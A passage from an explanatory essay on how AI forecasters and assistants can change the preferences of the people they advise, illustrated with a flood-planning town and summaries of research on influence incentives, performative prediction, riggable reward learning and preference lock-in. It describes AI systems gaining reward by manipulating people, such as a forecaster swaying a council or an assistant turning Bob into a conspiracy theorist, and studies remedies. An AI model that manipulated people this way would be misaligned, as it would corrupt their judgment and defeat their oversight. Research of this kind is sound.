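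Even the right standard might not be enough. Shemmer argues that the information the informed self can reliably convey to someone limits what it can reasonably want for them. An AI might correctly predict how the council would weigh a flooded home if it studied the matter for years. But if no report the council could understand and trust would bring it to the same view, the prediction would not give the council a reason it could use.

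### An AI that searches for what people want

The differences between accurate descriptions might be small enough to ignore, but the computer engineer Wei Dai argued in 2018 that an AI could do much greater damage to human values, even while sincerely trying to help. He started from a known weakness of machine learning. A program that recognizes ordinary photographs may fail on images unlike its training data, and an adversary can search for small changes to an image that make it fail. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. People formed their values in a limited range of situations, and their reactions outside that range may be close to random.

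An AI that tries to discover what people most want could therefore end up searching for inputs that make their judgment fail. It might offer them something as hard to resist as an addictive video game, or give them new powers faster than their moral views could develop. It might answer a sincere request for moral guidance with an extremely persuasive but wrong argument.

An AI can search through accurate descriptions in the same way. If it picked 5 of the 30 facts about a flood at random, the report would usually be unremarkable. But if it tested all 142,506 possible selections and kept the one the council found most illuminating, the report would probably be unusual, even though every sentence in it was true. Dai also saw that an AI may therefore not know how to ask people about their values without risking a change in their answers, and that if it is too cautious to ask, it may be unable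 to decide anything.

In the discussion that followed, one AI researcher replied that people use explicit reasoning as well as quick reactions. The researcher argued that such reasoning has worked well in conditions very different from those in which humans evolved, and that it can catch intuitive mistakes. Dai agreed that this gives some protection, but pointed out that reasoning and intuition can go wrong in the same direction. He doubted that the protection would hold against an AI that searched hard enough.

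Another participant asked how a person's values could be wrong when they are the standard for judging everything else. Dai answered that random reactions to situations far outside the normal range shouldn't count as someone's real values. That is plausible, but people with different values may disagree about where the normal range ends. As a commenter in *How to prevent “aligned” AIs from unintentionally corrupting human values?* wrote, "one ethical system's corruption is another ethical system's improvement". The commenter also noted that as people and AI influence each other, it will become harder to work out what people would have valued without AI.

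Dai argues by analogy and doesn't establish how often such failures would occur. They are less worrying for floods, which people have lived with and argued about for thousands of years, than for outcomes nobody has experienced, such as a technology that lets people redesign their own emotions.

### Rational disagreement with oneself

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez accepts that people can value the same outcome differently depending on how it is described, but he denies that this is always irrational. In *Frame It Again* (2020), he uses the example of Agamemnon from Greek tragedy, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail for Troy. Agamemnon would rather follow the will of the goddess Artemis than fail his ships and people, and he would rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

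Standard decision theory treats this as an inconsistency, because Agamemnon ranks one act both above and below the same alternative. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational, because each description draws attention to reasons that matter and Agamemnon may be unable to weigh them all properly from a single point of view. This defense applies only to people who know that the two descriptions refer to the same outcome.

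Relocation in the river town could be described as keeping 30 families safe or as breaking up an old neighborhood. A council member might know that both descriptions are true and still favor the plan under the first and oppose it under the second. Dietrich and List's model allows something similar, since different dimensions of an option can motivate a person at different times. A critic could reply that the council only needs one report that mentions both safety and the neighborhood. That would help a member who had overlooked one of them, but Agamemnon already knows everything such a report would contain and still has to decide how much each consideration matters.

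If Bermúdez is right, the equation behind the split can fail even for a fully rational valuer. Its failure would no longer prove that the council had made a mistake, but the council would still have to cast one vote, and the description it had in mind when it voted could decide the result. Bermúdez recommends looking at hard decisions through several frames, and an AI could help by supplying more than one. Someone would still have to choose the frames, but a council that sees two side by side can more easily notice how each one influences it.

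### Standards for better descriptions

Defenders of informed preference can also reply to Velleman that some representations are better than others, so the choice between them isn't arbitrary. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) separates informed preferences from ideal ones. Ideal preferences are those a person would have with complete information and unlimited mental ability, and Fumagalli accepts that the critics have cast doubt on them. Critics such as McQuillin and Sugden, whom Fumagalli quotes, call the idea of complete information "inescapably normative". Informed preferences require only accurate information and considered judgment, and how much information is enough can depend on the person and the choice. This standard is easier to meet, but someone still has to decide how much a council needs to know about a levee.

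Some rules for describing outcomes are hard to dispute. A report shouldn't make readers think a flood is more likely than the forecast says. It should include any fact that would change the council's choice. It should describe each plan in similar detail, so that readers don't favor one just because its description is more vivid. Rules like these would exclude many of the 142,506 possible selections.

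Requiring the AI to report only facts that could change the council's choice, and to describe each outcome in similar detail, would still allow more than one report. To tell which facts could change the choice, the AI has to estimate how much weight the council gives to different outcomes. Similar detail is also hard to define. Brown water in a kitchen is easy to picture, but a relocated family may lose touch with its old neighbors so gradually that there is little to show. The two accounts could be matched by number of words, number of images or emotional effect, and each method would produce a different report.

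The argument's fourth step concerns valuations, but a change in valuation doesn't always change the decision. The two plans tie when the council gives a flooded home a weight of 1.5. If every description that met the town's standards led the council to a weight between 1.6 and 2.2, it would relocate the homes whichever description it read. If the weights ranged from 1.2 to 1.8, the choice of description could change the decision.

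The town could find out which situation it was in by giving different groups of residents different accurate descriptions. It could also agree on rules for descriptions before it saw any forecast, much as voters under futarchy choose the welfare formula before the market opens. Residents would then make part of the choice that the AI would otherwise make through its wording. They would have to rely on their values, because the accuracy of a forecast doesn't determine how much space a lost neighborhood deserves in its description.

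## Formal models of when a forecaster influences the valuer

A town can write rules for how an AI describes a flood, but the AI will have an incentive to evade them if doing so improves its score. An influence incentive is a feature of an AI's objective that lets the AI score better by changing the valuer. Researchers can look for such incentives by diagramming how the AI's output affects its score, without examining its internals.

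### Paths from a decision to a score

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes connected by arrows that never form a loop. A decision node stands for what the AI chooses, and a utility node stands for what its training maximizes. A chance node stands for anything else that can vary, such as the height of a river or a person's opinion. An arrow means that one quantity directly affects another. If the arrow leads into a decision node, the AI can observe the quantity the arrow comes from before it chooses.

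Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, used these diagrams to define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an AI can affect its utility by way of some variable X. Take an AI that already follows its best policy. Now let X alone respond as if the AI had chosen some other action d, and leave the rest of the situation as it was. The AI has an instrumental control incentive on X if this changes its expected utility:

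E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the AI's utility, X_d is the value X would take under d, and the inequality has to hold for every optimal policy.

Everitt and colleagues proved that the diagram is enough to determine whether such an incentive is possible, without calculating these quantities. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path (a chain of arrows that all point forward) runs from the decision through X to a utility node. If there is no such path, no choice of numbers can create the incentive. If there is one, some numbers would create it, but the diagram doesn't show whether the real ones do or how strong the incentive is.

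Their main safety example is an AI that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The user's original opinions shape the AI's data about the user, which the AI consults when it picks posts. The posts affect both the user's later opinions and the clicks, and the later opinions also affect the clicks. Because a path runs from the posts through the later opinions to the clicks, the AI may have an incentive to influence those opinions. It might gain, for instance, from posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. It has no incentive to influence the original opinions, because no arrow leads to them from its choice of posts, even though different original opinions might well bring more clicks.

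Everitt and colleagues then changed the reward so that the AI is rewarded for the number of clicks that a separately trained model of the user's preferences predicts its posts would get. The posts still change the user's opinions, but no arrow leads from the changed opinions to the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would click with their original opinions. A model trained on people who had already read a long series of the AI's posts would include the effects of those posts in its predictions, so Everitt and colleagues suggest training it on posts that users see individually.

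### Diagrams for the river town

In the river town, the AI decides which report to send. The report affects the council's weights, and the weights affect which plan the council chooses. The weights and the plan both affect how satisfied the council is. If the town trains the AI on the council's rating of the plan, a path runs from the report through the weights to the rating. Suppose the council would build the levee after a plain report and rate that plan 6 out of 10, but would relocate the homes after a vivid report and rate that plan 9. The AI would earn 3 more points for sending the vivid report.

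Another path runs through the council's beliefs, which the town wants the AI to correct. The criterion flags both paths alike, so the designer has to draw beliefs and weights as separate nodes, as in Kanwal and Tran's model, and then decide which path to remove.

An AI that the town scores only on accuracy may still have a reason to change people's weights, depending on which floods count toward the score.

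| What the town scores | Path through the council's weights | Incentive to change the weights |
|---|---|---|
| The council's rating of the plan | Report → weights → plan → rating | Possible |
| Accuracy on floods that happened before the report | None | Ruled out |
| Accuracy on what happens after the report | Report → weights → plan → flood → score | Possible |

Suppose the town in the last case scores the AI by squared error, a common penalty. It counts a flood as 1 and no flood as 0, subtracts the announced probability, and squares the result. If the council builds the levee after an honest forecast of 10%, the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. If the council relocates the homes after an honest forecast that none will then flood, the penalty is 0. The AI therefore expects a lower penalty when the council relocates, because an empty floodplain is easier to predict. A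 description that raises the weight of a flooded home above 1.5 will lead the council to relocate, even if every sentence in it is true.

Bengio and colleagues propose consequence-invariant training, which never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers and so would forbid this kind of scoring.

### Removing the reward that flows through a person

Sometimes a designer can't avoid scoring an AI on events that its output affects. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed allowing that effect but excluding it from the reward. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate deliberately and a good reward for it is hard to specify. Political beliefs are one of their examples, and a council's weights also fit the definition.

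A path-specific objective rewards an action only for effects on the score that don't pass through the delicate part. The designer picks a default action, estimates the state the delicate part would have reached under it, and calculates the actual action's reward with the delicate part held in that state. In the town, the default could be the plain report. To score the vivid report, the designer estimates what the council would have done if it had read that report but kept the weights it would have had after the plain one. The council would have built the levee and rated the plan 6, so the vivid report loses its 3 extra points and earns 6.

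Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that has to reach an ice cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stayed there even after a push, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long route.

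If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. When Farquhar and colleagues made it choose at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path. They consider this flexibility desirable in many settings, though it is less reassuring in a forecaster that reports to a council. A forecaster trained this way would gain nothing by frightening the council, but if one of its reports happened to do so, it could adapt later reports to a frightened council and earn full reward for them.

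The method also gives the AI no reason to avoid the fright, because the plain and vivid reports now both score 6. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge such side effects. They argue that removing the incentive makes an AI safe only if the delicate part of the world is "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since influences already push people in many directions, but note that stability is hard to prove. In their simulated recommender, users' preferences drifted somewhat even when the system picked topics at random.

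When an AI acts over several steps, experiments alone can't identify the effect used in the objective, because nobody can observe one council both with and without its changed weights. The designer has to use a simulation or make further assumptions. Someone must also decide which parts of a person count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues call a complicated ethical decision. The default must be chosen too, and a plain report is still one description among many, so choosing it repeats the problem that Velleman raised about vivid information.

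### Learning values that the learner can change

The objectives discussed so far apply when the form of the reward is already known. In reward learning, the AI also has to find out what the reward is. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied an AI that learns people's values while acting on them. Such an AI might steer the learning toward values that are easy to satisfy.

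In the running example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Banking is the easier career, so it is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, while medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. The same learning rule can be safe or unsafe, depending on what the parents would answer.

Suppose a child chooses a career by asking one parent. If the parents always agree, the child learns an answer that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call this process uninfluenceable, because the reward depends only on the environment and the learner's actions can only reveal it. If the mother would certainly answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask, so the process is riggable. A process is unriggable if no policy changes the average of the reward functions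 the learner expects to end up with.

An agent can still influence which goal it gets from an unriggable process. Suppose each parent's answer depends on a separate fair coin. The chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks, but when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent determines the goal. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chess player who will play white and try to win for white if a coin lands heads, or play black and try to win for black if it lands tails. Before the toss, the player can swap the two goals and keep the colors the same, which means trying to lose whichever way the coin lands. The chance of each goal stays at one half, so the process is unriggable. But the player will swap them, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

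The river town's AI could face a riggable process. If it asks the council to weigh a flooded home after a plain report, it learns a weight of 1, and after a vivid report it learns 2, so it can choose which weight it will have to satisfy. Checking that the average weight across the region stays the same wouldn't be enough, because a set of reports could reverse what each town wanted without changing that average. The reports could do this by making flood-averse councils care more about old neighborhoods and neighborhood-minded councils care more about floods.

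Armstrong and colleagues proved that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds on average if the set of possible environments is large enough. They also showed how to make any process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on what the process would have learned if the AI had behaved differently. In the town, the AI could aim to satisfy the weights the council would have stated without any report. That protects the council from manipulation, but it also discards whatever the council would have learned from the report about mold in the walls.

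A second difficulty is that the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires the council's weights to exist before anyone asks about them. If the council works out a weight only while answering, which psychologists call a constructed preference, the AI has no existing weight to discover. The designer can still pick one way of asking and treat the resulting answer as the reward, but that choice then partly determines the weights.

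### Forecasts that come true because people hear them

An AI can also forecast people's valuations directly. Suppose it announces the chance, p, that a randomly chosen resident will approve of the relocation plan. Some residents approve whatever they hear, and others are more likely to approve if they expect their neighbors to. Let the actual chance of approval be

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If the AI announces 90%, actual approval is 74%. If it then announces 74%, approval falls to about 64%. Only a forecast of 50%, the solution of p = 0.2 + 0.6p, stays true after residents hear it. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. If the AI keeps replacing its forecast with the latest result, the forecast converges to 50%.

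Machine learning researchers call this situation performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020 for predictions that affect what they predict. They distinguish two kinds of solution. A performatively stable prediction scores best on the outcomes it produces, if we treat those outcomes as fixed. A performatively optimal prediction scores best when we judge each possible prediction on the outcomes it would itself produce.

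Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, asked which of these an accuracy score encourages. A strictly proper scoring rule gives the best expected score only to a forecaster who reports the true probability, as long as the report doesn't affect the event. Squared error has this property. In the approval example, the town could survey one random resident and apply the penalty to the answer:

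| Announced approval | Actual approval | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 74% | 0.218 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only honest forecast has the worst expected penalty. The reason is that the penalty has two parts:

expected penalty = (p − f)² + f(1 − f)

where f is the actual chance of approval. The first part measures how wrong the forecast is. The second measures how unpredictable residents are, and it peaks when they are evenly split. By announcing 100%, the AI adds 0.04 to the first part but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.16. It scores better by pushing residents toward agreement than by describing them correctly.

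Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper rule, not just squared error, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other forecast scores better. Setting aside forecasts that give some outcome zero probability, the best-scoring forecast will almost never be a fixed point if the response to forecasts is a smooth curve drawn at random under fairly mild conditions. For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows the maximum strength of the response can build a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, but the rule has to make accuracy matter enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee that the best-scoring forecast will be arbitrarily close to honest.

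How the AI is trained matters as much as the scoring rule, because two training methods that use the same formula for accuracy can lead to different forecasts. In the approval example, a method that adjusts the forecast to fit the latest outcomes, and treats those outcomes as fixed, leads toward 50%. A method that searches for the best score and takes the residents' reactions into account leads to 0% or 100%.

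### Choosing among forecasts that would all be true

The response to a forecast need not be a straight line. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run follows an S-shaped curve:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This curve has fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%. If approval of relocation responded to forecasts in the same way, a forecast of any of these approval rates would be correct once the AI announced it. Knowing more about the town therefore wouldn't help the AI choose among them.

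With repeated correction, the town's opinion would depend on the AI's first forecast, which is an accident of how somebody initialized the system. A forecast that started a little below 60% would fall to 10%, and one that started a little above would rise to 90%. Only a forecast that started at exactly 60% would stay there.

A scoring rule also rewards some fixed points more than others. The expected squared-error penalties at the three fixed points are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, so the AI would avoid the middle one. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this holds for any strictly proper rule: a fixed point that lies between others never scores best. If the AI could announce any number, it would do better still by announcing 100%. Approval would rise to 94.6%, and the expected penalty would fall to 0.054. In the newspaper's case, the AI would announce that a bank run was certain, which would make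 one very likely.

People could decide how to choose among several fixed points. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the software that releases the predictor's answers makes the choice, using explicit criteria that people can audit. If no fixed point exists, it can release the forecast that comes closest to being one. This prevents the AI from choosing for hidden reasons, but whoever writes the criteria has to decide whether a town where 90% approve of relocation is better than one where 10% do. A vote after the announcement can't settle this, because the announcement would determine how residents voted. They could vote beforehand, or the town could decide not to publish forecasts of approval.

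A response curve, like the council's vote, doesn't show whether people changed their beliefs or their values. Some residents may simply want to fit in.

### Conditional forecasts and repaired scores

Sometimes no forecast would come true once announced. A council that gives a flooded home a weight of 2 relocates the homes if the chance of a flood is above 7.5%, and otherwise builds the levee. Suppose the AI announces a single figure without mentioning either plan. If the figure is above 7.5%, the council relocates the homes and the true chance is 0. If the figure is 7.5% or lower, the council builds the levee and the true chance is 10%. If the true chance varied continuously with the announced figure, there would always be at least one fixed point, meaning a figure that comes true when announced, but here the council's decision makes the true chance jump at 7.5%.

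In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) give a similar example in which a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases leads to measures that prevent them. They propose forecasting the outcome separately for each action. The forecast "10% with the levee and 0% with relocation" remains correct whatever the council does. They prove that if we know only the arrows in the diagram, a correct conditional forecast is sure to exist exactly when the action blocks every route by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

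Floods meet this condition because a report can affect the water only through the plan the town adopts. Residents' satisfaction with a plan does not meet it, because a vivid report can change how they feel about living behind the levee even after the council has chosen it. The split is therefore better justified when the AI forecasts water levels than when it forecasts how people will judge the result.

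Conditional forecasts still need a score, which brings back the problem with the predictable floodplain. An AI can announce a false 20% for the levee, and if the council then relocates the homes, the 20% is never tested. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example with the same structure, in which the chance of success is 50% for one action and 25% for another. An honest forecaster leads the decision maker to the first action and has an expected penalty of 0.25. A forecaster who falsely reports 20% for the first action leads the decision maker to the second and lowers the expected penalty to about 0.19. Boeken and colleagues proved that no ordinary scoring rule avoids such problems in general, even when the correct conditional forecast exists.

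The first of their two remedies is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out for the decision maker, plus an accuracy bonus too small for the forecaster to gain by causing a worse decision. Under the council's original weights, the levee scores 5 higher than relocation, so a bonus of less than 5 would be safe. However, the proof takes the decision maker's utility as given. If the town calculated the payment from weights that the council stated after reading the report, the forecaster could raise its pay by changing those weights. The town would have to fix the weights in advance, as voters do under futarchy.

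The other remedy removes the reward for predictability. If the scorer can observe n comparable cases, it can estimate how wrong a forecast was with

(p̂ − p)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1)

where p is the forecast and p̂ is the share of cases in which the event happened. On average, this equals the squared gap between the forecast and the true probability, with no penalty for unpredictability. In the approval example with the straight-line response, the honest 50% now has an expected penalty of 0, and 100% has one of 0.04. Honest forecasts for the levee and for relocation would also both score 0, so the AI would gain nothing by moving the council from one to the other.

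This method needs at least two comparable cases for every action people take. A town can easily survey two residents, and a region can compare many levees, but a town with one levee has no second case. The method also can't choose among the three fixed points of the S-shaped curve, because all of them would score 0. Boeken and colleagues mention another approach, proposed by Hudson in 2025, in which several forecasters compete in a zero-sum game.

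### Influence that nothing rewards

Even a perfect scoring rule would control only what the AI gains from influencing people. The AI's output could still change the valuer if nothing in its training rewarded the change. Everitt and colleagues' definition deliberately excludes such side effects. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models one way they can arise.

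In the model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one. A judge, for example, can jail a defendant before trial, which is the safe action, or release them. The person can make two mistakes. Playing safe when the risk would have turned out well costs c₁, and taking the risk when it turns out badly costs c₂. If p is the person's estimate of the chance of a bad outcome, taking the risk has an expected cost of p × c₂, and playing safe has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c₁. The person should take the risk as long as

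p ≤ c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If both mistakes cost 1, the highest acceptable risk is 1/2.

Now an algorithm recommends the risky action. If the person plays safe anyway, and the risk would have turned out well, the person feels an added cost, d, for having contradicted the algorithm and been wrong. The rule becomes

p ≤ (c₁ + d) / (c₁ + c₂ + d)

With all three penalties set to 1, the highest acceptable risk rises to 2/3. A judge who puts the chance of a bad outcome at 60%, even after accounting for what the recommendation reveals, would then release a defendant they would have jailed without the added penalty. A similar penalty for wrongly contradicting a "safe" recommendation lowers the acceptable risk to 1/3.

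The algorithm's designer cares only about the two original costs. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the added cost never improves the designer's result and can make it worse, because people ignore useful information of their own.

The same thing could happen with the levee. Relocating the homes needlessly is 15 worse than building the levee, and building a levee that fails is 85 worse than relocating, so the council accepts a risk of failure of up to 15%. Suppose the AI forecasts a 10% risk but also recommends relocation. The council will relocate if it expects that having ignored this advice would make a flood feel as bad as if more than 50 additional homes had been lost. It will do so even though it accepts the forecast and weighs flooded and relocated homes as it did before.

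Whether this counts as a preference shift depends on where the added penalty comes from. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that it may come from a judge's fear of an inquiry or a doctor's fear of a malpractice suit. These are new consequences, and in Savage's scheme "a flood after we ignored the advice" would be a separate outcome from "a flood". They also derive the penalty from loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. If people treat the recommended action as their reference point, doing worse than it would have done feels like a loss, which is closer to a change in valuation.

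An AI that learns values from people's choices might miss this distinction, because a judge who accepts risks of up to 2/3 acts just like someone who considers needless jailing twice as bad as a harmful release. If the AI observed judges only when they had algorithmic advice, it could mistake the effect of that advice for their values, and then train the next system on those mistaken values.

Replacing recommendations with bare forecasts may not help. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test, and they extend the model so that the added loss from a mistake can grow with the score. Under that assumption, even an honest probability with no description can change how much people mind a mistake.

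The information in a recommendation can still outweigh the distortion it causes. In the paper's simplest example, the person and the algorithm each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad when the numbers add up to at least 1. If each kind of mistake carries a loss of 1, the person alone is wrong 25% of the time. A recommendation based on whether the algorithm's number is above 1/2 lowers the error rate to 12.5%. An added loss of 1 for wrongly contradicting a "safe" recommendation raises it only to about 13.2%. But McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that in other settings any recommendation is worse than none.

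One proposal is to give a recommendation less often if people follow it too readily, and to let the algorithm answer "don't know". A system that shows risk scores could withhold those near the risk at which the two actions are equally good, so that people rely on their own information in close cases. For the levee, that risk is 15% if a flooded home has a weight of 1 and 7.5% if the weight is 2, so the designer would need to know the council's weights before deciding which forecasts to withhold.

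## Which preferences should count once they have changed

If earlier forecasts have changed the council's weights, there are two sets, and the AI's designer has to decide which one counts.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must then choose between her earlier preferences and her present ones. The choice is harder if the assistant caused the change. An assistant trained to maximize Alice's future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be truly satisfied with a result that might have horrified her at the start.

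### When the person's evaluations can change

Researchers often model an AI's choices over time as a Markov decision process. This model consists of possible situations, possible actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a fixed rule that assigns a reward to each step. The AI looks for a policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

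In the dynamic-reward Markov decision process that Carroll and colleagues propose, it can. The AI's action a affects both the situation s and the person's evaluating state θ:

(s′, θ′) ~ T( · | s, θ, a)

T gives the probabilities of the new situation and the new evaluating state. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ, so a step that is good under one θ may be bad under another. This θ is broader than the one in Kanwal and Tran's model because it includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Carroll and colleagues group all three because current methods of learning rewards from people can't reliably separate them, but they think a change in belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function.

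A problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Someone then has to decide which of those reward functions should count.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's evaluations are:

| Bob's state | AI leaves him alone | AI shows him conspiracy theories |
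|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Bob, in his natural state, wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but once influenced, he wants it to always show them. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the AI earns whatever reward Bob would give at each moment, much as a recommender system earns reward for clicks. Its first act of influence scores −100, because Bob is still in his natural state, and each later one scores 100. Over H steps, the totals are

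always influence: −100 + 100(H − 1)

never influence: 10H

Over two steps, the AI earns 0 by influencing Bob and 20 by leaving him alone. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

One could object that Bob should report a larger loss at the start if so much depends on its size. Carroll and colleagues reply that the influenced Bob could then raise his own figures, and the natural Bob could raise his again, without end.

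Adding up rewards from different states also assumes that a point means the same in each. In another of their examples, a person in an ordinary state scores the AI's inaction at 5 and its influence at 0. Influence puts the person in a state where both scores are 20 higher, so inaction gets 25 and influence gets 20. The person prefers inaction in both states. Yet over three steps, the AI earns 15 by doing nothing and 45 by influencing the person twice and then stopping. Since a utility scale has no natural zero or unit, we can't tell from the person's preferences alone whether the extra 20 points are a real gain.

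The numbers in Bob's table also fit a different case. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she is energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she won't feel like it. Many people would side with the natural Bob and with the energized Diana. A formula that uses only the payoffs has to treat the two cases alike, so it can't agree with both judgments.

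### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an AI could maximize. Each has a plausible motivation, but each either permits influence people may not want or rules out too much.

| Objective | Which evaluations count | Reason for it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's evaluation at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Makes it worth influencing Bob over three or more steps |
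| Final reward | The person's evaluation at the end | People often judge better in retrospect | Gives earlier objections no weight |
| Initial reward | The person's evaluation at the start | An AI shouldn't gain from changing preferences if the changes don't count | Can lock in old preferences and still cause new ones |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations the person would have had without the AI | People change anyway | Gives up on improvements that only the AI could bring about, and can still cause unwanted influence |
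| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time evaluations, but only for policies that leave the natural course of preferences unchanged | This rules out influence directly | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The evaluation of the next step only | The AI can't plan to exploit later changes | Some influence pays off at once, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | The evaluation from one chosen state | If one point of view is correct, the AI should use it | Someone has to choose the state, and the AI may still move the person away from it |
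| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach | No version of the person should be worse off than without the AI | Often allows only inaction |

The "UD" in ParetoUD stands for unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among such policies, ParetoUD selects one that can't be made better for any version of the person without being made worse for another. This sometimes allows an AI to influence the person. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI could persuade Taylor to do either. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to remaining stuck, so the AI may encourage one of the careers.

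The usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it. Final reward can favor influence even in a single step. For example, showing Bob a conspiracy theory scores 100 by the preferences he has afterward, whereas leaving him alone scores 10.

### The reluctant poet

An AI may change a person's preferences even under initial reward, which looks like the safest choice because the AI gains nothing from new preferences that don't count. Carroll and colleagues show this with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will find that he dislikes the life.

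An AI that maximizes Derek's initial reward encourages him to become a poet and then to remain one, because he initially ranks that life highest. Living it changes his preferences. The result is a success by his original standard, but he now rates his life −10 at each step.

The AI has no instrumental control incentive here under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the change in Derek's preferences is only a side effect of the career. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's evaluations develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. This definition covers harmful side effects, but it doesn't distinguish them from changes the AI is rewarded for making.

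If Bob starts in his natural state, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are the only objectives that leave both him and Derek alone, unless someone picks a suitable privileged state for each case. Both objectives also leave Diana on the couch.

### Preference lock-in

Initial reward can also keep preferences from changing when they otherwise would. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI will keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he returns to his natural state, it will try to make him a conspiracy theorist again. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learns from a user who endorses unhealthy thought patterns may keep encouraging them after the user would otherwise have begun to question them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking people for their preferences again doesn't necessarily help, because by then they may sincerely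 ask for more of the same.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model lock-in across a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A person's values V move toward the values that best suit current conditions, E, and toward the assistant's picture of the person's values, M. The assistant updates M gradually. For one person, ignoring random changes and the influence of neighbors, the equations are

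dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, w is how fast the person adapts to conditions, and λ is how fast the assistant updates. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the distance between V and E settles at

v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002), the distance is 0.08, compared with 0.04 if the assistant has no pull. An assistant that updated five times as fast would reduce the distance to 0.048. In simulations with sudden changes in conditions, people took much longer to recover when their assistants had a strong pull and updated slowly. They kept using the assistants because, in the model, use depends on how well an assistant matches its user, even if both have fallen behind.

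Tomašev and colleagues prove that when conditions drift steadily, a stronger pull toward past values always makes the long-run result worse. The proof depends on two assumptions that favor this conclusion: there is a best set of values for people to move toward, and the assistant can only pull them back. An assistant that helped people understand new conditions might speed up their adaptation. Still, the model shows how lock-in can arise from an assistant that faithfully reflects its user's own values.

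A forecaster could have a similar effect if it used the council's past weights to decide which facts to report. A council that once cared little about old neighborhoods would rarely read about them, so it would have less reason to change its mind.

### Why a shorter planning horizon is not enough

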